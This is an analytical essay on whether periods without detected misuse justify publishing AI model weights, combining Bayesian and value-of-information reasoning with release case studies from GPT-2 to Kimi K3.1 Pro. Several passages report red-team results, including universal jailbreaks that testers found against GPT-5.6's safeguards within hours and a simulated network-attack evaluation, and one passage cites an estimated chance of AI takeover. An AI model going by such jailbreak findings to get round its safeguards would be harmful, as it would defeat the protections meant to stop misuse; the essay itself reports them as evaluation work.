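Better tests can move the minimum. Kaur considers a red-team campaign, in which skilled testers adapt their attacks as they go, that would break a dangerous model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If one such campaign fails to break a model, the odds that the model is dangerous drop to a ninth of what they were. A campaign that also breaks 90% of dangerous models, but breaks 85% of safe ones, is far less informative. To learn these rates, testers have to try their methods on models already known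 to be dangerous or safe, and laboratories almost never report the results.

Another possible way around the limit is to break a rare event into more likely steps. A one-in-a-million event can require six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous step has happened. Testers can estimate each of those chances with far fewer trials. *SCARCE* (2026) describes a method that learns suitable steps from data, so that experts don't have to design them. Breaking an event into steps helps only if the harm goes through steps that testers can observe.

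### From test requests to time in use

Kaur's formula also applies to a release stage if we replace np, the expected number of harmful answers, with dλT, the expected number of detected events. If d = 0.5 and a safe model leads to no events, a dangerous model must have a misuse rate of at least 2.8 severe events a year for a quiet interval in the six-month stage to halve the odds of danger. The dangerous model in the running example has a rate of only 0.5, so a quiet interval would reduce the odds by less than half.

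The size of the update also depends on the event rate assumed for a "safe" model. If a safe model led to one severe event every four years, the likelihood ratio would rise from 0.88 to 0.94, and a 10% probability of danger would fall only to 9.5%. A developer that reports how much a quiet interval reassures it should therefore say what it means by a safe model.

A developer can speed up testing by buying more requests and running them in parallel, but it can't shorten the months that an attacker needs to prepare. Testers also see every answer, whereas a developer may never hear about an attack. To estimate severe events per year from the share of test requests that get harmful answers, a developer would need to know how many people make such requests and how many of them go on to carry out an attack.

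One clear advantage of time in use is that the requests come from real users. Kaur compared the requests in the AdvBench and HarmBench benchmarks with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. The benchmark requests were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real ones. This doesn't show that benchmark requests differ from real attacks, since the real requests came from ordinary use, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. But without some reason to think that test requests resemble real ones, we can't infer any limit on harm in use from a clean test.

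Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state a similar assumption in their work on AI agents. Their limits hold only if an agent is no more likely to succeed at any step in the real world than it was in the test, whatever has happened before. The test can't check this. Drawing conclusions from a quiet interval requires a comparable assumption about the transfer factor k.

A developer that has both a clean test and a quiet interval can multiply the two likelihood ratios only if the results are independent given whether the model is dangerous, and often they won't be. If the same classifier scores the test answers and monitors the users, it will miss the same kinds of misuse in both.

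## When can the evidence from a stage not change the release decision?

Six months without detected misuse lower a 10% probability of danger to 8.9%. If the developer would keep the weights private at either probability, it has learned something about its model, but the evidence doesn't change its decision. To find out when this happens, we have to add the benefits and harms of publishing the weights to the calculation.

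### The release threshold

Suppose the developer can either publish the weights or withhold them and keep selling access to the model. Withholding is the baseline, with a value of zero. Publishing is worth B if the model is safe and B − H if it is dangerous. B includes only the benefits beyond those of the hosted service, such as lower prices, privacy and research that needs the weights. H is the total extra harm expected over the years from publishing a dangerous model, whether from many attacks or from a small chance of a huge one.

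If the probability of danger is p, publishing has an expected value of:

(1 − p) × B + p × (B − H) = B − pH

This is positive as long as p is below B/H, which is the release threshold:

p* = B/H

If the harm is 100 times the benefit B, p* is 1%. At a 10% probability of danger, publishing is worth B − 10B = −9B, so the developer should withhold the weights even though the model is probably safe. At 0.5%, publishing is worth B − 0.5B = 0.5B, so the developer should publish them.

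### Planning for each result

The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after seeing the evidence instead of before. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts the Polish philosopher's 1931 example of a photographer deciding whether to travel to a country town, where he can take pictures only if the weather is fine. A free forecast would help him if he would go after a good forecast and stay at home after a bad one. If he has promised a client to go in any weather, even a perfect forecast can't help him decide.

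The statistician I. J. Good proved the general result in 1967. Let g(k, j) be the probability of result k multiplied by the expected value of action j after that result. Someone who waits for the result can choose the best action each time, and so expects:

Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j)

Someone who decides beforehand has to choose one action for all the results, and so expects:

maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j)

The expected value of choosing after seeing the result can't be lower than that of choosing now, because a person who waits can still choose the same action every time. If one action is best whatever the result, the two values are equal and the information is worth nothing. In *Don't look now*, Ahmed and Salow (2017) think Good's theorem may be false in some cases. They instead advise making your act depend on the answer to a question, and think looking first is rational only when it is a way to do that.

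Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer developed methods for such calculations at Harvard Business School and published them in 1961. Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, describes teaching them to business students as a four-step tree in which the decision-maker chooses an experiment, sees the result, chooses an action and then learns the truth.

A release stage of a certain length is an experiment with two possible results. The developer either detects at least one severe event (an alarm) or detects none (a quiet interval). It then publishes or withholds the weights, and eventually the world learns whether the model was dangerous. Before the stage begins, the developer can work backward from these outcomes and write down what it would do after each result. If it would make the same choice either way, it doesn't need the stage for this decision.

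### A developer that starts above the threshold

At a 10% probability of danger and a threshold of 1%, the developer would withhold the weights if it had to decide today. It would also withhold them after an alarm or after six quiet months, when publishing would still have an expected value of about −7.9B. Since neither result would change the decision, the value of information is zero.

Lowering the probability from 10% to 1% requires the odds to fall elevenfold. In the running example, that takes ln 11 / 0.25, or about 9.6 years without detected misuse, and even then the developer would only be indifferent between publishing and withholding. Reaching 1% in a six-month stage would require a statistical power of about 91% instead of 12%.

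Six quiet months could change the decision at 10% only if the threshold were between 8.9% and 10%, which means the harm would have to be 10 to 11.2 times the benefit. If the harm is smaller than that, the developer should publish without waiting for the evidence, and if it is larger, the developer should withhold the weights even after six quiet months. A developer that says it was seriously worried before a stage like this, and that six quiet months reassured it enough to publish, is therefore almost certainly making a mistake, because the evidence could change its decision only if its worry had been barely strong enough to stop it from publishing.

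### A developer that starts below the threshold

If the developer puts the probability of danger at 0.5%, it would publish today. Six months without detected misuse would lower its estimate only to 0.44%, which would not change that decision.

But an alarm would change the decision, because in this example it proves that the model is dangerous. The developer would then withhold the weights and avoid a loss of H − B, or 99B. The chance of this happening is the probability that the model is dangerous multiplied by the power of the stage, so the value of information is:

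0.005 × 0.1175 × 99B ≈ 0.058B

Knowing for certain whether its model was dangerous would be worth 0.005 × 99B, or about 0.5B, to the developer. The stage has 12% power, so it provides 12% of that value. The same six months therefore have some value to this developer, although they had none for the more worried one, and all of that value comes from the chance of an alarm.

| Probability of danger before the stage | Best action today | After six quiet months | After an alarm | Value of the stage's information |
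|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Publish | Publish | Withhold | 0.012B |
| 0.5% | Publish | Publish | Withhold | 0.058B |
| 1% | Either | Publish | Withhold | 0.116B |
| 1.1% | Withhold | Publish | Withhold | 0.028B |
| 10% | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold | 0 |

The information is most valuable when the probability is at the 1% threshold, where the developer is undecided. Above the threshold, the value falls quickly and reaches zero at 1.13%, because six months without detected misuse can't lower a probability that high to below 1%. Such a period can therefore change a decision to withhold into a decision to publish only if the initial probability is between 1% and 1.13%.

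This makes it hard to give general advice on how long a stage should last. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises developers to hold back the weights until no substantial harms have emerged "over a sufficient time period" and they have enough confidence in their risk management. In the running example, a developer that starts at 10% would need 9.6 years. A developer that starts at 0.5% doesn't need any time without detected misuse to justify publishing, though it may still want to wait in case there is an alarm.

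Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to test a patient before treating them. Pauker and Kassirer, who introduced the threshold approach to medicine in the 1970s, worked out two limits on the probability of disease for any imperfect test. If the probability is below the lower limit, the doctor shouldn't treat even after a positive result, and if it is above the upper limit, the doctor should treat even after a negative one. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) gives such limits for hospital patients with HIV who may have tuberculosis, based on what doctors in South Africa said they would do. For stable patients, a common molecular test could change the decision if the probability of tuberculosis was between 8.2% and 97%. For unstable patients, the range was 0.08% to 23%. At a probability of 30%, the test could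 therefore change the decision for a stable patient but not for an unstable one, whom the doctors would treat whatever the result.

Withholding the weights is like treating the patient. It is the cautious choice, but it has a downside if nothing was wrong. De Rooij and colleagues' formulas for medical tests also give the 1.13% limit for the release stage. The lower limit is zero because the running example has no false alarms.

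### What the delay costs

Good's theorem assumes that nothing is lost by gathering information, but a developer that would otherwise publish today loses some of the expected net benefit by waiting. Suppose the weights would be useful for three years before better ones replaced them, with the expected benefits and harms spread evenly over that time. At a 0.5% probability of danger, publishing now is worth 0.5B, and a six-month delay loses a sixth of that, or about 0.083B. The information is worth only 0.058B, so on these numbers the developer shouldn't wait for it. If the weights would be useful for ten years, the delay would lose only 0.025B and the stage would be worthwhile.

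A developer that would withhold the weights whatever the stage showed loses nothing by running it, since there is no release to delay, but the stage can't help with the decision.

The delay may also be worthwhile for other reasons, such as giving software vendors time to patch. Commey shows this in a model of how release policies affect social welfare. In the model, the laboratory commits to a policy and a date in advance, so nothing it sees during the stage can change its decision. With some inputs, the best policy is still to give selected defenders early access and publish the weights later.

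### Four conditions under which the evidence can't matter

The evidence from a stage can't affect a sensible release decision if any of these conditions holds:

- The developer would withhold the weights today, and a quiet interval is too weak to bring the probability of danger below the threshold.
- The developer would publish today, and an alarm is too weak to bring the probability above the threshold.
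- The expected gain from the evidence is smaller than the cost of the delay.
- The developer has already committed itself to the release, or the weights have leaked.

Real alarms are often ambiguous, so they can be weak evidence. A developer might find that a group of hackers used its model before a serious attack, but be unable to tell whether the model made a difference. Suppose such a finding is five times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. A developer that started with a 0.1% probability that the model is dangerous would then be at 0.5%. That is still below its 1% threshold, so it should still publish. A finding would need a likelihood ratio of about 10 to change the decision. Two independent findings of this kind would be enough, because their combined ratio of 25 would raise the probability to 2.4%.

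Many people would find it absurd to publish a model's weights just after an alarm like that. They may be right, but then they don't really believe the 0.1% or the 1%. It is better for the developer to find this out before the stage, when it can still correct its numbers, than to adjust them afterwards to fit the decision it wants.

Even a perfect alarm can't change the release decision if the developer is committed to releasing. Good's theorem assumes that people will choose the best action once they have seen the result, as Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge*. A developer that has announced a release date can still cancel, but if it wouldn't do so after an alarm, it is like the photographer who has promised to go. After a model leaks, as Stable Diffusion did, the developer can no longer choose whether to release it. An alarm may still prompt governments and possible victims to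 prepare, but that decision is separate from the release decision.

### When the alarm is the catastrophe

For severe misuse, the first case detected may be the disaster that the developer wanted to prevent. Skyrms illustrates the problem with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. When Abbott keeps asking whether it is dry, Costello says he is sure because he lit it a little while ago. Good's theorem doesn't apply to this test, which used up the match, because the theorem assumes that the experiment doesn't change what it measures.

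In the running example, a dangerous model leads to an average of two severe events for every one that the developer detects in time. The value of 0.058B also assumes that none of the harm H has happened when the alarm comes. If the attack that triggers the alarm has already done a fifth of that harm, withholding the weights saves 79B instead of 99B, and the value of information falls to about 0.046B. If the attack has done nearly all of it, as a single pandemic might, the alarm is worth almost nothing. But a widely reported attack could inspire others and leave more harm to prevent than the developer had expected.

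A stage would therefore be a reasonable way to find out whether a model enables harms that come in many moderate events, such as criminals breaking into banks, but a terrible way to find out whether it enables harms that come all at once, such as terrorists starting a pandemic.

### Disputed benefits and harms

One could object that nobody knows B, H or the prior probability of danger, so the whole calculation rests on invented numbers. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note that researchers have hardly studied how well expert judgement can replace the missing historical data. They also find that developers apply their own limits inconsistently. Some treat reaching a limit as a reason not to release a model, others add safeguards, and many leave out the safety margin that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires.

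Medicine has the same problem, even though it has better data. According to de Rooij and colleagues, calculations based on the harms of tuberculosis and its treatment suggest treating one common form when the probability that a patient has it is above 2% to 3%, but most doctors say they would not treat below 20% to 50%. One explanation is that doctors mind causing a death more than allowing one.

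In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), Greenblatt weighs the harms and benefits of publishing the weights of models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Greenblatt guesses that this would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world in which only well-guarded closed models have this ability. Most of these expected deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which by Greenblatt's count killed around 30 million people. An added chance of about a third of a percent per year would give 100,000 expected deaths. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the damage is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset it, open weights would have to raise GDP by about 0.1% to 1% more than a closed release would, and Greenblatt doubts that they do.

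For the benefits, MIT Sloan reports an estimate by Nagle and Yue that the AI industry could save about $25 billion a year if customers switched to open models wherever those were better. The figure leaves out the costs of switching. It also leaves out benefits other than savings, which B should include. A single new model would add only part of this market-wide saving, so the table compares both the full amount and a tenth of it with Greenblatt's range.

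| Benefit per year | Harm per year if the model is dangerous | Release threshold | Best action at a 10% probability of danger | Best action at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | $100 billion | 25% | Publish | Publish |
| $25 billion | $1 trillion | 2.5% | Withhold | Publish |
| $2.5 billion | $100 billion | 2.5% | Withhold | Publish |
| $2.5 billion | $1 trillion | 0.25% | Withhold | Withhold |

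The threshold varies by a factor of 100, and the best action changes with it, but six months without detected misuse wouldn't change the best action in any row. With a benefit of $25 billion and a 10% probability of danger, those six months would change it only if the harm were between $250 billion and $280 billion a year. People who disagree about the harm by a factor of ten therefore have good reason to debate whether to publish, but very little reason to wait for a period without detected misuse to resolve the debate.

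The running example also overstates how much evidence a quiet interval provides here. If a dangerous model would cause a pandemic about once every 300 years, and the developer would detect half of those pandemics in time, six months without a detection would lower the probability that the model is dangerous only from 10% to 9.99%.

Greenblatt's own conclusion depends heavily on what counts as a benefit. Greenblatt thinks publishing such models would probably do more good than harm, because outside researchers could use them to study how to control later, far more powerful systems, and because the public would learn sooner what AI can do. Greenblatt puts the chance that AI systems take over at roughly 30%, and the expected share of humanity that dies from this and other causes at perhaps 20%. That is about 1.6 billion people, so reducing that toll by one part in 16,000 would make up for 100,000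 deaths. If B is larger than H, p* is above 100%, and no evidence of misuse could justify withholding the weights.

This argument is fragile because it depends on weighing a fairly concrete harm against a tiny change in a huge, very uncertain number. One commenter replied that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. Greenblatt agreed that the effect was quite uncertain, doesn't campaign for such releases, and calls them unilateral and aggressive unless an impartial body makes the decision. Greenblatt also expects publication to become harmful once models can greatly speed up AI research or the development of new biological weapons.

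Commey's model shows the same sensitivity without putting a price on lives. It compares four policies: controlled access, early access for defenders followed by publication, immediate publication with default safeguards, and immediate publication with minimal restrictions. Commey chose illustrative inputs rather than estimating them from data. With the baseline values, early access for defenders scores −1.067, barely ahead of immediate publication with safeguards at −1.112, while controlled access scores −1.459. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs and counted how often each policy was best, which does not give the probability that a policy is right. Controlled access was best in 18% of the combinations, but in 8% when Commey narrowed the input ranges and 32% when Commey widened them.

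The model is more useful for deciding what to count in B and H. If a hostile state already has a comparable AI model, H should exclude the harm that the state would do even if this one were withheld. If that harm is half of H, excluding it doubles p* from 1% to 2%. Defenders who could use the weights to protect themselves add to B and raise p* further. Large numbers of new, less skilled attackers add to H and lower p*.

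The threshold also depends on whose benefits and harms count. In Commey's model, a private laboratory considers only its own profit and the share of the harm it bears. If a developer received all of the benefit but bore a tenth of the harm, its threshold would be 10%, compared with 1% for society. Starting from a 10% probability of danger, the developer would be undecided before the stage. Six months without detected misuse would then be enough for it to favour publishing the weights, even though society would still be better off if it withheld them.

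### More than two options

Real developers can do more than publish or withhold. They might offer hosted fine-tuning, for example. Suppose this option yields 0.4B and does a harm of 10B if the model is dangerous. Comparing the three options at each probability gives two thresholds:

| Probability of danger | Best option |
|---|---|
| Below 0.67% | Publish the weights |
| 0.67% to 4% | Offer hosted fine-tuning |
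| Above 4% | Do neither |

With more thresholds, weak evidence can change the decision in more places. Six quiet months would lower a developer's estimate from 4.2% to 3.7%, which is low enough to justify offering fine-tuning, or from 0.7% to 0.62%, which is low enough to justify publishing. An ambiguous alarm with a likelihood ratio of 5 would raise another developer's estimate from 0.15% to 0.75%, which would still justify offering fine-tuning but not publishing. Each range of starting estimates where such evidence changes the decision is still narrow, and a developer that starts at 10% should offer neither option after six quiet months.

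Developers can also change the model before they publish it. Greenblatt suggests removing virology data from the training material, which might reduce the biological risk by a factor of two or three, although attackers could later train the model on such data. A reduction of that size would raise a 1% threshold to 2% or 3%. A developer that starts at 2.5% would be below the threshold after a threefold reduction, whereas three years without detected misuse would lower the probability only to 1.2% in the running example, which is still above 1%.

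The order in which people get access matters too. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to compare immediate public release with giving a new model to defenders first, while attackers have only the previous generation. In a case study of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, giving defenders the model first was better across the whole range of costs the researchers examined.

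Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, treat release as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no choice. In their model, a company learns about a technology both by expanding its use, which may be impossible to reverse, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. They prove that a regulator can get the best guaranteed result by limiting how far the company may expand in each period and adjusting that limit as evidence comes in. The limit works even if the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or how much it cares about harm to others. Moving slowly is valuable in this model because the company can still stop if bad news arrives.

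A developer can follow this advice quite closely while it hosts the model, by adding users and features a few at a time. It can't publish the weights of the model it is worried about in similarly small steps.

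## What have developers concluded from quiet intervals since 2019?

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the clearest case of a developer citing a period without detected misuse as a reason to publish a model. Developers of later models have mostly given other reasons, even when they released the models in stages.

### GPT-2's four stages

GPT-2 could continue a piece of text for several fairly coherent paragraphs, which was remarkable at the time. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released the other three in May, August and November.

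Anyone could download each version once it was out, so between releases OpenAI was deciding whether to publish a larger model, given what people had done with the smaller ones. It was never deciding whether to move from a monitored service to open weights.

| Version (parameters) | Published in 2019 | Time in public before the final release | 95% upper limit on detectable misuse events per year |
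|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | 9 months | 4 |
| 355 million | May | 6 months | 6 |
| 774 million | August | 3 months | 12 |
| 1.5 billion | November | None | No limit |

Nine months without detected misuse are consistent with up to four detectable events a year, but only the smallest version had been public that long. The 774-million-parameter version, the best guide to the full model, had been public for about three months, so its record is consistent with up to 12 detectable events a year. Only OpenAI and its research partners had used the full model.

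### What OpenAI watched and what it found

OpenAI couldn't see what people did with downloaded copies of its model, so it had to look elsewhere for signs of misuse. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation and organised hate movements. It also consulted security experts and officials in defence and intelligence.

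The researchers sorted possible attackers into three tiers. The lowest tier was people with little skill or money, who might be ideologically motivated or just curious. The middle tier was moderately skilled programmers who could build a malicious product, such as a spam tool. The top tier was highly skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as state-backed hackers. Forums are a reasonable place to look for the two lower tiers, which often coordinate in public. The top tier is much harder to observe, and OpenAI said it couldn't devote significant resources to countering it.

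OpenAI found people discussing misuse on the forums, but no direct misuse. A few of these people had explicit plans, though the group seemed to understand little about machine learning. OpenAI attributed the discussion to the press coverage in February, and it had declined by mid-May. Some people later discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had written code for it. In November OpenAI said publicly that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

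OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats, and Solaiman and colleagues added that sophisticated criminals or governments might be working on misuse unobserved. They knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2, and they concluded from the quiet months only that less skilled attackers were a less immediate threat than they had thought.

That conclusion was reasonable, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose GPT-2 had been as attractive to amateurs as OpenAI feared, so that 100 groups a year tried to build something malicious with it, and OpenAI had a 5% chance of noticing each. OpenAI should then have expected 100 × 0.05 × 0.75 = 3.75 detections in nine months, and the chance of seeing none would have been about 2%. If state-backed groups ran four operations a year and OpenAI had a 1% chance of noticing each, the chance of seeing none in the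 same period would have been 97%. The same nine months could therefore be good evidence about amateurs but almost no evidence about state-backed groups.

### OpenAI's other reasons

The quiet interval was one of several reasons OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model. OpenAI's partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text on a ten-point scale. The full model scored 6.91, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. OpenAI said the small increase from the 774-million-parameter version to the full model made it more inclined to release the latter.

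This was arguably better evidence than the nine months, because it bears on the transfer factor k. If the full model's fake news is hardly more convincing than that of a model people already have, the rate of that kind of misuse shouldn't rise much. But a k close to 1 only means that the previous stage's limit of 12 events a year still roughly applies.

By August, OpenAI had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that an independent researcher announced he would publish his own copy in defiance of OpenAI's strategy, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. If attackers can soon get a comparable model anyway, withholding GPT-2 prevents less harm.

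OpenAI also pointed to GPT-2's benefits, such as tools that help people write or complete computer code, and wanted researchers to have the full model so they could learn to detect its output. OpenAI's detector detected about 95% of the full model's text, a rate the company considered too unreliable to use alone. By November others had released larger models, but OpenAI kept to its schedule, partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

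Some evidence did suggest that GPT-2 could be misused. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, another of OpenAI's partners, trained the model further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI reported this result but still published the full model.

In August, OpenAI said it planned to publish the full model within a few months, but that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version or a partner's results could change the plan. It didn't say how much misuse would be enough. Still, the stage had a chance of being useful, because OpenAI had said publicly that such findings could affect its decision.

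### Whether later events could prove OpenAI right

The kind of harm that OpenAI feared did occur, but the documented cases discussed earlier involved later models. For example, the Russian influence campaign that OpenAI disrupted in 2026 used ChatGPT. This fits two expectations from 2019: that misuse would become more likely as machine-written text became more reliable, and that an easy-to-use interface could make misuse possible for unskilled people. Solaiman and colleagues thought it would be hard to predict when the second would happen.

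Even if no one had detected misuse of GPT-2 after November 2019, that couldn't establish whether nine quiet months were good evidence about the model. Better models soon became available, so attackers had less and less reason to use GPT-2, and people who came across its text in a spam campaign would have had trouble tracing it to the model.

A good outcome can also follow from a bad inference. If a developer puts the probability of danger at 10% and publishes without looking at any evidence, it will still be right about the model nine times out of ten. A few later cases of misuse would not have proved OpenAI wrong either, because two spam campaigns a year would have been well within the limit of four.

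We can judge the inference only by what OpenAI knew at the time. By that standard, it was reasonable about amateurs misusing the smaller versions but weak about everything else.

### Stable Diffusion and gpt-oss

Stability AI had no chance to draw a conclusion from the first stage of Stable Diffusion's release, because the model's weights leaked after 12 days. Only researchers had access until then, so even perfect monitoring would have missed the people who later used the model to make fake intimate images.

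OpenAI did not release gpt-oss in stages. In July 2025 it was about to publish the model, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports that chief executive Sam Altman postponed the release indefinitely for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". Aidan Clark, OpenAI's head of research, explained the high standard by saying, "This one can't be deprecated." The company published the weights in August.

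The public couldn't use gpt-oss during the delay, so the absence of misuse wasn't evidence of safety, and OpenAI didn't claim it was. It relied on tests, including the study in which its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. Altman said he didn't know how long the work would take. Leaving the end date open is sensible when a delay is for testing, because the developer can wait for the results.

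### Claude Mythos Preview

In early April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. The partners were to use it to find flaws in their own code before attackers had an equally capable tool. About two months later, on 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

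Anthropic said it was adding partners because defenders needed the model. The first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the new partners included providers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. It did not argue that two months without misuse showed the model was safe.

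Such an argument would have been weak. Even if none of the first 50 partners misused the model or let anyone else do so, the rule of three means the chance of either happening at any one partner over two months could still be as high as 6%. At that rate, nine cases would be expected among 150 similar newcomers. Anthropic had a better reason to trust the newcomers, because each had to meet its security requirements before getting access.

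Anthropic made general access conditional on safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing the model's hacking skills. As far as Anthropic knew, no developer had yet built any. Waiting alone can't meet this condition, and two months without detected misuse among vetted partners don't show whether such safeguards exist.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI began a limited preview of its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June 2026 and opened them to the public 13 days later, on 9 July. About 20 organisations had access during the preview, according to AlgeriaTech. The models stayed on OpenAI's servers throughout, so the company could reverse its decision to widen access.

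In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said that the US government had asked for the preview, that the company already planned a general release in the coming weeks, and that it didn't want this kind of process to become the norm. Fortune (2026) links the limited rollout to an executive order of 2 June, in which President Trump told agencies to build a framework for vetting models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the government cleared the wider launch after the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran additional tests. Techopedia's *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6* calls the model the first frontier release held back for government approval.

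OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview whether its safeguards constrained misuse and whether they got in the way of legitimate work. Twenty trusted partners doing their normal jobs can show fairly well whether the safeguards hinder legitimate work. They can show little about misuse, because they have no reason to attack the safeguards unless someone asks them to.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published with the public release, opens with the six things the company considered most important to know about the models' safety. They cover the models' abilities, safeguards, tests and benefits to defenders, but not the absence of misuse during the preview.

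OpenAI judged its models' abilities against "Critical", the highest level in its risk framework. The strongest model, Sol, found flaws in the code behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, along with building blocks for attacks, but didn't produce a complete working attack by itself. To test its safeguards, OpenAI used 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks, which get around a model's safeguards for many different requests. The best one it found initially succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

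Outside testers' findings were less reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block each one, but the institute expected to find more like them. The testers had more information about the safeguards than a real attacker would, including live feedback on what the filters flagged. Even so, OpenAI launched the models knowing that someone would probably get past the safeguards again.

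This is defensible for a hosted model, since the company can block a new jailbreak after launch and ban the people who use it, but it would be a very weak argument for publishing weights.

Even with no detected misuse, the 13 days would have ruled out only rates above 84 misuse events a year. Testers who tried to break the safeguards succeeded in hours, but 20 partners with no wish to break them could have used the models for years without revealing the same weakness.

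### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI took two models to the final release stage, open weights, in 2026, and each time it announced in advance a deadline for releasing the weights.

The first, Kimi K3, became available as a hosted service on 16 July, with the weights due by 27 July. On 23 July the UK institute and its American counterpart published a joint test of the model (CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive hacking. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and GLM-5.2, the best open model at hacking until then, averaged 11.

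Moonshot released the weights as promised, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. The finding about safeguards perhaps shouldn't have changed Moonshot's decision, as people who download a model can remove its safeguards. The other results showed that Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models but clearly ahead of any hacking model that people could already download. A developer could reasonably publish or withhold on that evidence, depending on how it weighed the two comparisons. But the test came out only four days before the deadline, which left little time to consider the results.

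Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced on 24 October that the model was available to everyone through the company's apps and API, and promised the full weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on 5 November that the weights were on Hugging Face. The hosted stage therefore lasted about 11 days, slightly less than Stable Diffusion's, but far more people could use the model during it.

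Moonshot justified the release on the grounds that it had removed hacking-related material from the model's training data and tested the result on recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux operating system. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the model had to write a working attack from the source code and a short hint, with three attempts per task. It solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material included. Maier welcomes the comparison but points out that 81% is still high.

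Moonshot also says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier" of hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Maier adds that the company considered K3.1 Pro behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

Neither account says what finding during the 11 days would have stopped the release, or mentions any monitoring for misuse. The principle does imply one such finding, that K3.1 Pro was better at hacking than every existing model, but Moonshot could check that before the hosted stage and evidently thought it had. If Moonshot would have kept its release date whatever misuse was reported, the stage met one of the four conditions under which evidence can't affect the decision. We don't know whether it would have, because a company can break a promise when something goes badly wrong. But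 Moonshot could easily have said in October what would be bad enough to delay the release.

### The move towards tests and safeguards

The table shows what a quiet interval could have established in each case if the developer had detected every event. It doesn't imply that all the intervals were free of misuse.

| Release | Interval | Who had access | 95% upper limit on events per year | Main grounds for the next step |
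|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 9 months | Anyone, to smaller versions | 4 | Little sign of misuse, small gain in credibility, replication by others |
| Stable Diffusion | 12 days | Researchers | 91 | None, because the weights leaked |
| gpt-oss | None | No public access | No limit | Tests, including of altered versions |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2 months | About 50 partners | 18 | Defenders' needs |
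| GPT-5.6 | 13 days | About 20 partners | 84 | Tests, safeguards and government clearance |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 11 days | Anyone, as a hosted service | 100 | Removal of hacking data, comparison with closed models |

Only OpenAI in 2019 gave the absence of misuse as a reason for moving to the next stage. Six releases are a small sample, and companies don't publish all of their reasoning. A quiet preview may well reassure people inside a company even if it isn't mentioned in the system card. But in public, the leading developers now defend their releases mainly by citing tests and safeguards.

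Developers can now get better evidence than OpenAI had in 2019, when it relied on surveys, forum monitoring and a few partners' experiments. They can ask skilled people to attack a model and learn of weaknesses within a day. The intervals between release stages have also become too short to support much of a conclusion, even if developers wanted to draw one.

Tests are also limited as evidence, because outsiders have to trust whoever ran them. Maier notes that nobody outside Moonshot can check the company's key comparison, which used an internal benchmark.

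Developers can also rely on quiet intervals indirectly, by comparing their models with other companies' models. Maier reports that Moonshot argues hacking ability should spread gradually and open access helps defenders. That argument doesn't depend on whether anyone has misused the closed models. Pointing to the three quiet months since those models became public would add little, because that record is consistent with a rate of up to 12 severe events a year and another company's safeguards were in place at the time. Anyone who used those months to justify open weights would have to estimate k again.

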